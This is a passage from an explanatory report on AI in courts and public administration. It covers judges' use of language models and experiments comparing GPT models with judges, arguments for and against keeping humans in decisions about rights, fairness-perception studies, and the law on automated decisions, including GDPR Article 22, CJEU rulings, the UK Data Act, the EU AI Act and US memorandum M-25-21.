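Confidentiality limited the pilot further. The court couldn't guarantee that the data would stay in Canada, so it told judges not to enter personal or confidential information from ongoing cases. A judge who followed that instruction couldn't have used an AI assistant to summarise a confidential file. The pilot is reasonable evidence that judges find AI useful for editing and looking things up, but it provides almost no information about how they treat an AI-generated account of the evidence.

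### Language models deciding the same cases as judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested how a language model would decide a case by itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an imaginary war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions of the file made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while sympathy influenced the judges and precedent had little effect on them. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like the judges, but did not succeed.

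In 2026 they repeated the exercise with the newer GPT-5, using an experiment about which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original study did so 52% of the time.

These results undermine the assumption that judges always know more law than the model and can correct its mistakes. If a model applies a clear rule more reliably than the judge does, some overrides will make the ruling legally worse. But in both experiments, the researchers gave the model a tidy set of facts they had written themselves. In a real case, most of the work may be deciding which witness to believe or which of 400 pages matter. An experiment also can't show whether a judge who softens a rule for a sympathetic defendant is making a mistake, because that depends partly on what a judge's role should be.

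The experiments also did not test judges working with a model. If a judge is right half the time and a model is always right, their combined score could fall anywhere between the two, depending on when the judge defers to the model. The Pakistani study comes closer to testing this, but it has no list of correct answers.

### Where courts draw the line

In September 2026, Québec's courts issued joint guidelines that limit generative AI to certain tasks for judges at every level, from municipal courts to the Court of Appeal. According to CFJC Today, judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to find information within specified sources, and for some administrative work. They may not use it for substantive legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, or deciding the outcome, or to draft those parts of a ruling. They must verify its output, and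 "no error can be attributed to the tool used".

A fifth of the Pakistani prompts delegated judgment, which would clearly break these rules. Many of the 60% that asked for information might break them too, because the guidelines don't allow AI as a source of legal authority. Judges may use it to find a passage in a named statute, but apparently not to ask what the law is.

In practice, the rules allow less than the list of permitted tasks suggests. Judges may ask AI to polish their own writing, but to protect confidentiality they should not give it draft judgments or notes about ongoing cases, which are presumably what they most want to polish. Five months after the pilot report called AI viable in a judicial setting, Québec's judges still had no approved, secure tool. The Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* presents the guidelines as particularly important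 for that reason. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) thinks that judges elsewhere also lack good options, and proposes that the judiciary run a secure environment for testing the most advanced models.

Some courts have been stricter. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, said in its 2024 guidelines that it did not use AI to make decisions or prepare reasons for them, because AI does not reason about the particular case. The Newfoundland and Labrador Court of Appeal does not authorize any use of generative AI by judges or their clerks, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

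Los Angeles County allows much more. The blog post *gort-appointed attorney* (2026) describes a pilot in which judges can use a tool called Learned Hand to draft tentative rulings in their own style, provided that a person checks the result. In California, judges can issue a tentative ruling before a hearing to tell the lawyers how they are inclined to decide. A judge who forms that inclination by reading a generated draft may be anchored by it, like the participants in the Spanish experiment who saw the AI's wrong rating first. The lawyers would then be arguing against a view the draft helped form. Nobody has published a test of whether Learned Hand has this effect. Judges might reduce the risk by writing down a provisional view before opening the draft, though judging first gave only limited protection in the Spanish experiment.

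Pakistan's approach is also permissive. Its Supreme Court requires judges to verify JudgeGPT's references and preserve human oversight, but the official training covered drafting as well as research. With so few judges for so many cases, a ban would make people wait longer for decisions. *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026), a Daily Journal commentary, makes this argument for American courts and finds their workload more worrying than AI drafting. In *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026), law professor Lawrence Lessig opposes shaming judges over opinions written with AI. Kralik, a retired judge, worries in *Keep humans on the bench* (2026) that the pursuit of efficiency will weaken judicial independence and transparency.

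Whatever one thinks of AI drafting, shaming judges who use chatbots gives them a good reason to hide it, and then nobody can check what the chatbot contributed. Newsom's published exchange about the trampoline attracted criticism that he would have avoided by keeping the exchange private.

Any rule that allows AI for some tasks but not others is hard to enforce for the same reason. A ruling whose reasoning came from a model can look the same as one that a judge wrote and used a model only to polish. The Pakistani researchers could tell the difference, at least roughly, because they had the logs, but a judge who uses a private chatbot account leaves no logs with the court.

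The rules also tend to leave out the court staff who use AI. Canadian Lawyer counted 21 Canadian courts with guidelines on generative AI for lawyers and litigants, but only three said they had rules for how law clerks can use it. In the two American rulings of 2025, an intern and a clerk had used the AI.

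## Why decisions about rights are said to need a human

Québec's judges may use a language model to polish their writing but not to weigh evidence. Accuracy alone can't justify that restriction, because in one experiment GPT-5 applied a legal rule correctly far more often than federal judges did. Lawyers and philosophers have given several other reasons for keeping a person in charge of decisions about liberty, benefits or family life. People often group these reasons under "human dignity", but they call for different safeguards, and some don't require a human.

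Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, which came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told this story, and the law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, treats it as a powerful example in favor of such a right. He rejects the right, however, and argues that Taylor should have had a better machine instead.

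### Attention to the individual case

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. A tool like the PSA almost by definition cannot, because it scores a defendant by what happened to other people with similar records. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts an algorithm's knowledge of a population with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

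But judges generalise too. A magistrate who expects a defendant with three missed hearings to miss a fourth is relying on experience with other defendants. Short decision trees could reproduce most of the bail decisions in Harris County. Huq adds that designers can give a machine detailed evidence about one person, while a human may rely on statistics. He also asks why bail predictions should need a different kind of evidence from seat belt and vaccination requirements, which governments base on population-wide evidence. One answer is that seat belt laws apply to everyone, while bail decisions send only some people to jail.

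Huq takes the objection more seriously when the decision is about what somebody has already done. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can be 90% confident that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if the screen had been red, while the owner would have said "blue" either way.

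Suppose 90% of benefits claims with a certain pattern are fraudulent, and an agency treats every such claim as fraud. An honest claimant whose claim fits the pattern gets the same penalty as a dishonest one. Huq accepts that penalties based on this kind of evidence won't deter people, since honesty doesn't help them avoid them. But he thinks deterrence is the state's concern, so its absence gives the claimant no right to object. He seems to dismiss her objection too quickly, because she has lost any control over whether the state punishes her. She would be in the same position if the pattern were right 99% of the time. She needs a decision based on her own payslips, though, and software might be able to check those.

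Sabera makes a similar objection to predictive tools in criminal justice in *Beyond “Fairness”*. She argues that punishing people based on predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals, and that making the tools fairer can't fix this. Her argument also applies to predictions made by people. If she is right, a judge who adds a year to a sentence because young men often reoffend violates the same right.

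### Reasons a person can contest

Danielle Citron's 2008 paper *Technological Due Process* describes benefits systems that left people unable to challenge decisions. In American law, proper notice means telling people what the agency is deciding, what evidence it has and how it will reach a decision. Two systems, CalWIN and TIERS, cut off benefits without warning. Colorado's system, CBMS, kept no record of the rules it applied, so nobody could give a claimant a full explanation. Its programmers had also changed some of the rules when coding them. CBMS asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars, and it applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Patients could not challenge these limits unless they knew the software had applied them.

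*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) makes a related argument about courts, basing a right to explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision.

Huq replies that people often don't get reasons from humans either. Police stop people in the street without explaining why, and the US Supreme Court turns down appeals without comment. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as hard to understand as an algorithm. Huq also argues that machine decisions do have reasons, because people choose a tool's purpose, data and inputs when they build it.

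Those are reasons for having the rule, but a cancer patient needs to know why the agency applied it to her. She may not need a person to tell her, because an audit trail, one of Citron's main remedies, would record every fact and rule the system used. Citron also warns that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right, and that American courts don't disqualify them for this as they would for a financial interest in the case. A clear printout might therefore help a patient more than a sympathetic official who can't see how the computer reached its answer.

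### Someone who answers for the decision

If a named official refuses Taylor's application, she knows whom to question, and a supervisor or court knows whom to hold responsible. But when one company builds the software, another supplies the data and an agency runs it, each can blame the others. Having to answer for a decision may also make officials more careful. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) reviewed research on AI in government and found that accountability seems to counteract some effects of automation bias.

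But the person who signs a decision may have had little to do with it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Suppose a Spanish police officer accepts a low VioGén rating and the woman is later killed. Because the officer could have raised the rating, an inquiry can blame their judgment, even if they had little time for the case and almost all of their colleagues accepted such ratings too.

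Albright's work on Kentucky, however, suggests that an official recommendation shields judges from blame when they follow it. Whether an official takes the blame for a bad recommendation probably depends on whether other people think the official should have overridden it.

Québec's rule that judges can't attribute any error to the tool is reasonable for a judge who chose to use it and had time to check the result. The same rule would make a caseworker with a long queue and no choice of software a "crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little control over. The senior official who bought the system, set its threshold and decided how many staff would review its output is as easy to identify as the caseworker and had far more control over the outcome.

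### Power that an official may not hand on

Zerilli and colleagues also describe a legal objection unrelated to blame. When a British statute gives a power to a minister, only the minister or the department's staff may use it, unless the law allows them to delegate it. They also may not "fetter" their discretion, for example by following a policy without considering the individual case. An official who accepts whatever the department's algorithm recommends may be fettering that discretion. If an outside company developed the algorithm, the official may have delegated the decision to that company. Zerilli and colleagues think uncritical reliance probably breaks these rules, even if every recommendation is correct. They looked for similar concerns in six other countries, including France, India and the United States, and found that automation bias had not become a major legal issue in any of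 them.

The American version of this argument is about expertise. Calo and Citron (2021) point out in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies have so much power because people trust them to use expert judgment. If an agency hands its judgments to software, the reason for giving it that power becomes less clear. The question about beggars in Colorado shows how policy can change without any expert deciding to change it.

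A legislature can answer the objection about delegation by passing a law that lets software decide, so the objection amounts to a demand for democratic permission. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) goes further, arguing that agencies that use machine learning responsibly might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than agencies do now.

Zerilli and colleagues advise agencies to bar human operators from interfering with a system's output where the system performs much better than people. This advice conflicts with the rule against fettering, because an official who isn't allowed to interfere has no discretion left. An agency could not lawfully follow it where a statute gives the decision to an official, unless the legislature changed the statute first.

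Legislatures often leave room for discretion because they can't foresee every case. Citron argues that agencies shouldn't automate rules that let people plead extenuating circumstances, because software can't anticipate them. That argument was stronger in 2008, when these systems ran on fixed rules, than it is now, when a language model can read an excuse nobody thought of in advance. She also treats the word "may" in a statute as a sign that the choice belongs to a person, and that argument doesn't depend on the technology.

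### Being heard by someone who understands

Many people want to explain themselves to whoever is deciding their case, even if it won't change the result. Huq cites research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler in which people who had a chance to be heard by an official were more likely to obey the law afterwards. Other researchers have challenged this evidence. A human official can also understand what it would mean to lose a home or a child, and might show mercy.

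Huq doubts that people always feel more respected by a human. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, the human may be a stranger who judges them in a few minutes and dislikes them. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and Huq suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same. He argues that mercy is no basis for a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. He suspects that the demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary.

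Users' comfort with Woebot is weak evidence about how people would feel about a machine that could take away their homes, because Woebot had no such power. And if some claimants prefer a machine while others want a person, an agency could offer both. The argument about mercy also proves less than it seems to, because prisoners would lose something if nobody could grant pardons, even though no prisoner has a right to one.

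### Errors repeated across thousands of cases

Some mistakes can't be undone. Compensation doesn't give back months in jail or a childhood spent in care, and it may come too late for someone the government has deported into danger. Automation can also repeat the same mistake for many people, as Robodebt did.

Agencies may also correct only the errors that embarrass them. Citron gives the example of the American "No Fly" list. Officials will probably study and fix the matching software if a terrorist gets onto a plane, but probably not if it mistakes a four-year-old for a terrorist. If they fix only the errors that let terrorists through, the software becomes stricter over time.

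But software that makes the same mistake in every case also needs fixing only once, which is an advantage over a thousand prejudiced caseworkers. Citron shows that American courts may miss this advantage. They decide how much procedure a person should get using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the person's interest and the likely benefit of extra procedure against the government's interests, including cost. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 to find the fault in the code that wrongly cost a claimant $3,000. In her case alone, the expert isn't worth the money. If the same fault affects 1,000 people, finding it protects $3 million, but a court that considers only her case would still weigh the $20,000 against her $3,000.

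Huq concludes that agencies should spend their limited resources on testing the whole system, because correcting Taylor's case alone would leave the fault in place and might delay its repair. But Taylor needs somewhere to live this winter, and an audit next spring would come too late. Huq also acknowledges that individual complaints can reveal faults that testers missed. Those complaints help only if somebody acts on them, which officials failed to do with Robodebt.

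### The case for letting the machine decide

All these arguments compare a machine with a careful, attentive official. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start instead with the well-documented errors and biases of human administration, and recommend asking whether AI is likely to do better than the system it would replace. Langford (2020) also wants critics of automation to consider the trade-offs between human and machine failure.

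Human failure goes beyond the disagreements between magistrates in Harris County. Huq's main example is federal sentencing. Federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq acknowledges that differences alone don't prove an arrangement is flawed, since the earlier, more uniform sentences could have been bad too. A growing racial gap is harder to defend. He also cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made risk assessments less accurate.

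Software is also easier to test for bias than a human decision-maker is. An auditor can run the same application through a program twice, changing only the applicant's surname. Nobody can do that with a judge deciding real cases, because the judge would remember the case.

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, uses a thought experiment to argue that we should judge a decision-maker by its output rather than by how it thinks. In his test, a program and about ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which are the program's. The program is good enough if it does at least as well as the average human. For legal opinions, the panel would judge which one is most persuasive. Courts would first use AI to draft opinions, and if judges consistently accepted the drafts, courts could let it decide cases. Volokh expects this to make the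 legal system cheaper, as well as fairer and more accessible to poor and middle-class people.

When Volokh wrote this, he thought programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. Judges in Los Angeles can now get draft rulings from AI, so the first stage of his plan has begun. His test could go wrong, though, because judges may accept drafts without checking them. Persuasion has a similar weakness, since a panel that reads only the ruling can't tell whether it omits something like the tenant's letters. Volokh proposes a different test for findings of fact, but a court would have to apply it to what the draft omits as well as what it includes.

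Solove and Matsumi (2024) are sceptical of both the "Awful Human Argument", that machines can decide better than people, and the "Better Together Argument", that machines can improve human decisions. They object that algorithms change the nature of the decision. Allegheny County's tool, for example, could be better than child protection workers at predicting removals from home but no better at judging whether a child is safe.

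Huq ends by suggesting that people might instead have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do when they describe a risk score, to mean that the tool doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. He would not use machines where there is too little past data, or for decisions with an ethical element. He presents these as technical limits, which made sense for the predictive tools he had in mind. But a language model will answer an ethical question as readily as any other. Anyone who wants people to decide such questions now needs an argument of principle, and Huq rejects most of the available ones.

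### If the AI made no mistakes

To see which arguments depend on accuracy, imagine a system that always finds the right facts and applies the law correctly:

| Argument for a human | With an AI that made no mistakes | What else might meet the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Grave errors, repeated across cases | Disappears | Testing, audits and quick repair |
| Reasons to contest | Weaker, because fewer people have grounds to object | An audit trail and a clear explanation |
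| Attention to the individual | Remains, at least for blame and punishment | Evidence of what the person did |
| Someone who answers | Remains | A named official in charge of the system |
| Power that may not be handed on | Remains | A new law |
| Being heard by someone who understands | Remains | Possibly nothing |

Only the last argument clearly requires a person to deal with each case, and that person would need the power to change the result. An official who listened kindly to Taylor and then read out the computer's refusal would do more harm than good if this made her think she'd had a hearing.

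Real systems make mistakes, so the arguments about accuracy still matter for now. These arguments will weaken as AI improves, because there will be fewer errors to catch and reviewers will probably become worse at catching them. Zerilli and colleagues report that automation bias seems to grow as systems get better. But an agency can know its system has become accurate only if somebody keeps checking a sample of its decisions. Manchanda and colleagues also insist on recourse, their term for having people available when the algorithm is wrong, the data are wrong or the circumstances are unusual.

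### Why a refusal needs more control than a grant

If software had approved Taylor's application, hardly any of these arguments would apply. She would have had nothing to contest and no need to plead her case, and the agency could usually have corrected a mistaken approval later. The rule against delegating power also covers approvals, but applicants rarely sue when they are approved.

American courts already require more procedure when more is at stake. Citron explains that the government must hold an evidentiary hearing before it ends someone's Medicaid. But when nine students faced temporary suspension from school, the Supreme Court held that they were entitled only to some kind of notice and a chance to respond, not a full hearing.

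Huq considers a right to human review for refusals only, and isn't convinced by that either. He expects that wealth and education will predict who appeals better than the strength of their claims does, and that reviewers will wrongly grant some appeals. He is right that this can increase the number of errors. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, of which 100 are valid. Sixty people with valid claims appeal, and so do 300 people without them. If the reviewer decides 80% of each group's appeals correctly, 48 valid claims and 60 invalid ones succeed:

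| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 100 | 52 |
| Invalid claims granted | 0 | 60 |
| Total errors | 100 | 112 |

But the two errors may not be equally bad. If wrongly refusing a claim does three times as much harm as wrongly paying one, appeals reduce the total harm from 300 units to 216. In this example, appeals are worth having, apart from their cost, as long as a wrongful refusal is more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Most people would probably put the ratio far higher for asylum or food benefits, though perhaps not for a parking permit. Appeals also don't help the 40 people in the example who had valid claims but never appealed. When the harm is severe and hard to reverse, an agency therefore has good reason to review refusals before they take effect instead of waiting for complaints.

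A decision that favours one person can harm another. Releasing a defendant helps the defendant but may endanger a victim. When housing is scarce, approving one family's application may mean that another family waits. An approval can also seriously harm the recipient if the agency later demands the money back, as happened to Dutch parents, so automatic payments are low-risk only if the agency bears most of the cost of its own mistakes.

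Automating only the approvals could also affect people whose claims the software doesn't approve. An official who sees only those claims may treat the lack of approval as a warning sign, even if the software marked them simply as "needs review".

### How little human review people ask for

The public may not be able to tell whether human control is real. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human made some of the decisions and an algorithm made others. In a hybrid version, a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation, either thoroughly or briefly, and had the final say.

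Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone. Overall, a hybrid in which a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation eliminated this gap, even when the review was minimal. White and conservative participants rated the hybrid as fair as the human, but among Black liberals it closed only part of the gap. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Hermstrüwer, 2026), a seminar summary of the research, also reports that Black participants considered the hybrid less fair than White participants did. Black participants may have distrusted the algorithm, the reviewing judge or both. Their caution has some basis, because judges in Virginia and Kentucky were more likely to reject lenient recommendations for Black defendants.

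Earlier work had suggested that people want the human to be more involved. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked people about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. According to Langenbach's summary of the study, *How Does the Computerization of Decision Making Affect Perceptions of Fairness?*, people thought it fairest for a human to decide with an algorithm and stay highly involved. The results of the two studies may differ because the decisions were of different kinds. In both, people judged procedures that the researchers described to them. Someone whose own freedom was at stake might care much more about how long the judge spent on the file.

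Whether a procedure seems fair also depends on whether it includes a hearing and an understandable decision. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, human judges averaged 4.4 out of 7 for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly under 4, as Innovation Origins reports. But an AI judge that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision scored as well as a human who did neither. Attitudes can also shift with the comparison people have in mind. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. When people first thought about AI making hiring decisions, they became more worried about discrimination by human recruiters.

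Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. An agency can apparently win public acceptance by having an official glance at the algorithm's recommendations, and a proper review would cost more without making the procedure look any fairer to most people. The official is also the obvious person to blame if something goes wrong, which can shield the software from criticism. People like Taylor can therefore end up no better protected than before.

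## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

Many laws require more than the brief human check that most participants in the fairness experiments thought was enough to make an algorithm's recommendation fair. Some forbid agencies from leaving certain decisions to software alone, and others require agencies and software makers to plan for human oversight. Courts have also set limits in individual cases.

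Suppose an official at a benefits agency receives 200 claims a day that software has flagged as overpaid. The software proposes stopping each payment, and she clicks "approve" every time. In a working day of seven and a half hours, she has two and a quarter minutes per claim. Whether the law treats these decisions as hers or the software's affects what the agency must tell claimants and sometimes whether it can stop their payments.

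### Decisions that software makes alone

France adopted an early version of this limit in January 1978. Its data protection law barred courts from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on automated processing, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The best-known rule of this kind today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, as stopping a benefit does. Article 22 describes protection from such decisions as a right, but the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), treats it as a prohibition, so an agency can break the law even if the claimant never objects.

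The prohibition has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by national or EU law. A benefits agency will usually need such a law, because a claimant who depends on the money can hardly consent freely. The law must include safeguards, which according to the CJEU include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. A separate EU directive sets a similar limit for police and courts dealing with crime.

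Rijo explains that under guidelines European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, Article 22 still applies to a decision if the human reviewer simply approves every score. Otherwise, an agency could avoid Article 22 by employing someone to approve each score with a click.

A court would need to know what the official looked at, because it couldn't decide the question from the official's workload alone. Two and a quarter minutes may be enough to compare one payslip with one reported wage, but not to sort out the earnings of someone with three employers.

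Regulators have an easier task when no human took part in the decision. In October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had automatically blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Even with no dispute over a human reviewer's role, drivers waited at least four years for a ruling, which isn't yet final because Uber has appealed.

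### When the score is already the decision

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It explained its methods in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the duty to explain the score would fall on the lender, which lacks the information to do so, rather than on SCHUFA, which produced the score and could explain it. A Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary points out that the ruling depends heavily on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

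The ruling concerned contracts, but similar reasoning could apply to the benefits official. If the tax authority produces the flags and the benefits agency stops the payment in nearly every flagged case, the flag might count as the decision, even if the official reads each file. The reasoning is less useful when one agency does both, because that agency has the information and is responsible either way. In that case, a court would have to decide whether the official's review was meaningful.

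A claimant can more easily prove that an official regularly agrees with a tool's recommendations than prove what the official was thinking. But an official who carefully reviews a very accurate tool's recommendations will also regularly agree with them, so the SCHUFA test might treat even a perfect reviewer's decisions as automated. The consequences would be limited because a law with proper safeguards could authorise such decisions.

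### Explanations and who can demand one

Another woman, in Austria, could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the company behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, sent her a score that showed very good credit. In its 2025 ruling on the case, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is short and clear enough to help someone contest the result.

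If software flags a benefits claim, the agency might have to explain that the software compared the claimant's reported wages with her employer's records and found a difference in March. The agency couldn't refuse just by claiming that the method is a trade secret. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the company must instead give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information.

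This right to an explanation is tied to decisions that Article 22 covers, so an agency that says its official made the decision can argue that it owes no explanation. Yet the claimant may need the explanation to show that the official only approved the software's result. An agency that adds a reviewer who does very little could therefore give claimants less information than one that admits its decisions are automated.

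### The British test of meaningful involvement

British agencies have had different rules since 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. An agency can generally let software decide if the agency tells the claimant about the decision and lets her respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive information such as health data, as most disability benefit decisions do.

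The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The country's data protection regulator gives more detailed criteria in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). They would apply to the official roughly as follows:

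| What the reviewer should do | The official with 200 files |
|---|---|
| Act before the decision takes effect | Yes, if she approves each file before the payment stops |
| Have authority and discretion to change it | Yes, if she can reject a flag |
| Understand the system's logic and limits | Doubtful if nobody explains why a claim was flagged |
| Consider the relevant information | Doubtful in two and a quarter minutes, except in simple cases |
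| Do this for every decision | No, if she checks 20 files and clicks through 180 |

The last criterion is the strictest. Under the ICO's draft, spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement because they leave some decisions unchecked. Properly checking 20 of the 200 claims would make those 20 decisions human and leave the other 180 automated. Spot checks might still be the best way to find a fault in the software.

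People who only enter data don't count as meaningfully involved. A Polish caseworker who interviewed someone but accepted their profile without assessing it would fail the ICO's criteria. Designing the software doesn't count either, because it happens long before anyone decides a particular case.

The ICO had already advised in 2019 that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply automated recommendations. That advice is hard to follow when the system is accurate, because careful reviewers would usually agree with it. The newer criteria are more useful because they concern what reviewers do rather than how often they disagree with the system.

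If the official fails the test, the agency can keep using the software but must offer the safeguards. Admitting that the software decides and hiring a few people to handle complaints may be cheaper than paying for 200 proper reviews a day. That would be more honest than pretending the official reviews every file, but it would mainly help people who complain, and few Dutch parents complained.

The Act also contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision by these services counts as entirely automated only if the process doesn't include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The official's decisions would pass this test because she has a button for rejecting each flag, even if she never uses it. Police must generally meet the stricter test, but they don't have to tell a suspect about an automated decision if doing so could harm an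 investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision, and their involvement must be meaningful.

The rules for ordinary agencies could still change. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that specify which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A draft impact assessment that the ICO (2026) published with the guidance reports evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently.

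### Designing systems for oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. It doesn't mention the opposite problem of people rejecting good advice, although the evidence that judges and caseworkers do this is at least as strong.

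Another article of the Act requires agencies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The benefits official could have a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a day's training, yet still approve 200 files a day without reading them. The Act sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require anyone to measure whether she catches errors. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, criticises oversight rules because they are based on the assumption that people can do the oversight required of them.

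Before an agency acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match. But police and border agencies don't need the second person if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. Several closely match the systems that courts and agencies already use:

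| Area | Examples of high-risk uses | Similar system |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | Assessing eligibility, or granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming benefits | The Dutch risk model |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim, or the reliability of evidence | VioGén in Spain |
| Migration and asylum | Assessing risks posed by travellers, or helping examine asylum, visa and residence applications | Software that checks evidence in an asylum claim |
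| Justice | Helping judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | A tool like JudgeGPT |

Some uses on this list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a use is exempt if the software performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The last exemption could be very broad, because almost anything done before a decision prepares for it.

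The Act limits the problem by treating any system on the list as high-risk if it profiles people. The software that flags the official's 200 claims would therefore probably not be exempt if it evaluates claimants' personal circumstances. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interprets the Act for the other cases. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reports that the draft requires a narrow reading of all four exemptions. Cuatrecasas adds that an agency can't use the exemptions for one part of a larger system if the combined outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission acknowledges that even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

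A summary of a court file is hard to classify. Omitting something like the tenant's letters could decide the case, even though summarizing may look like preparation, especially if the judge makes the decision. A summary also helps the judge interpret the facts, which the annex lists as a high-risk use. A narrow reading of the exemption would probably keep such a tool under the high-risk rules, but this will be uncertain until a court rules on it.

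None of these duties applies to the listed uses yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the uses in the annex. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make most older systems comply, unless they changed the design significantly before then. However, since February 2025 the Act has prohibited AI that predicts, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime.

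The Act also partly closes the gap in the GDPR's right to an explanation. When a decision based on a listed high-risk system seriously affects someone, that person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, so an agency can't avoid it by showing that an official approved the decision.

### American federal agencies

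Vought's memorandum, known as M-25-21, sets rules for American federal agencies' use of high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety, even when a person oversees the AI and has the final say. If the official worked for a federal agency and its software's flags were the main reason for stopping payments, the rules would apply however carefully she reviewed the flags.

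M-25-21 presumes that certain uses are high-impact. They include:

- setting or predicting outcomes in bail, sentencing, probation and parole
- assessing risks posed by people who seek to enter or stay in the country, including asylum seekers
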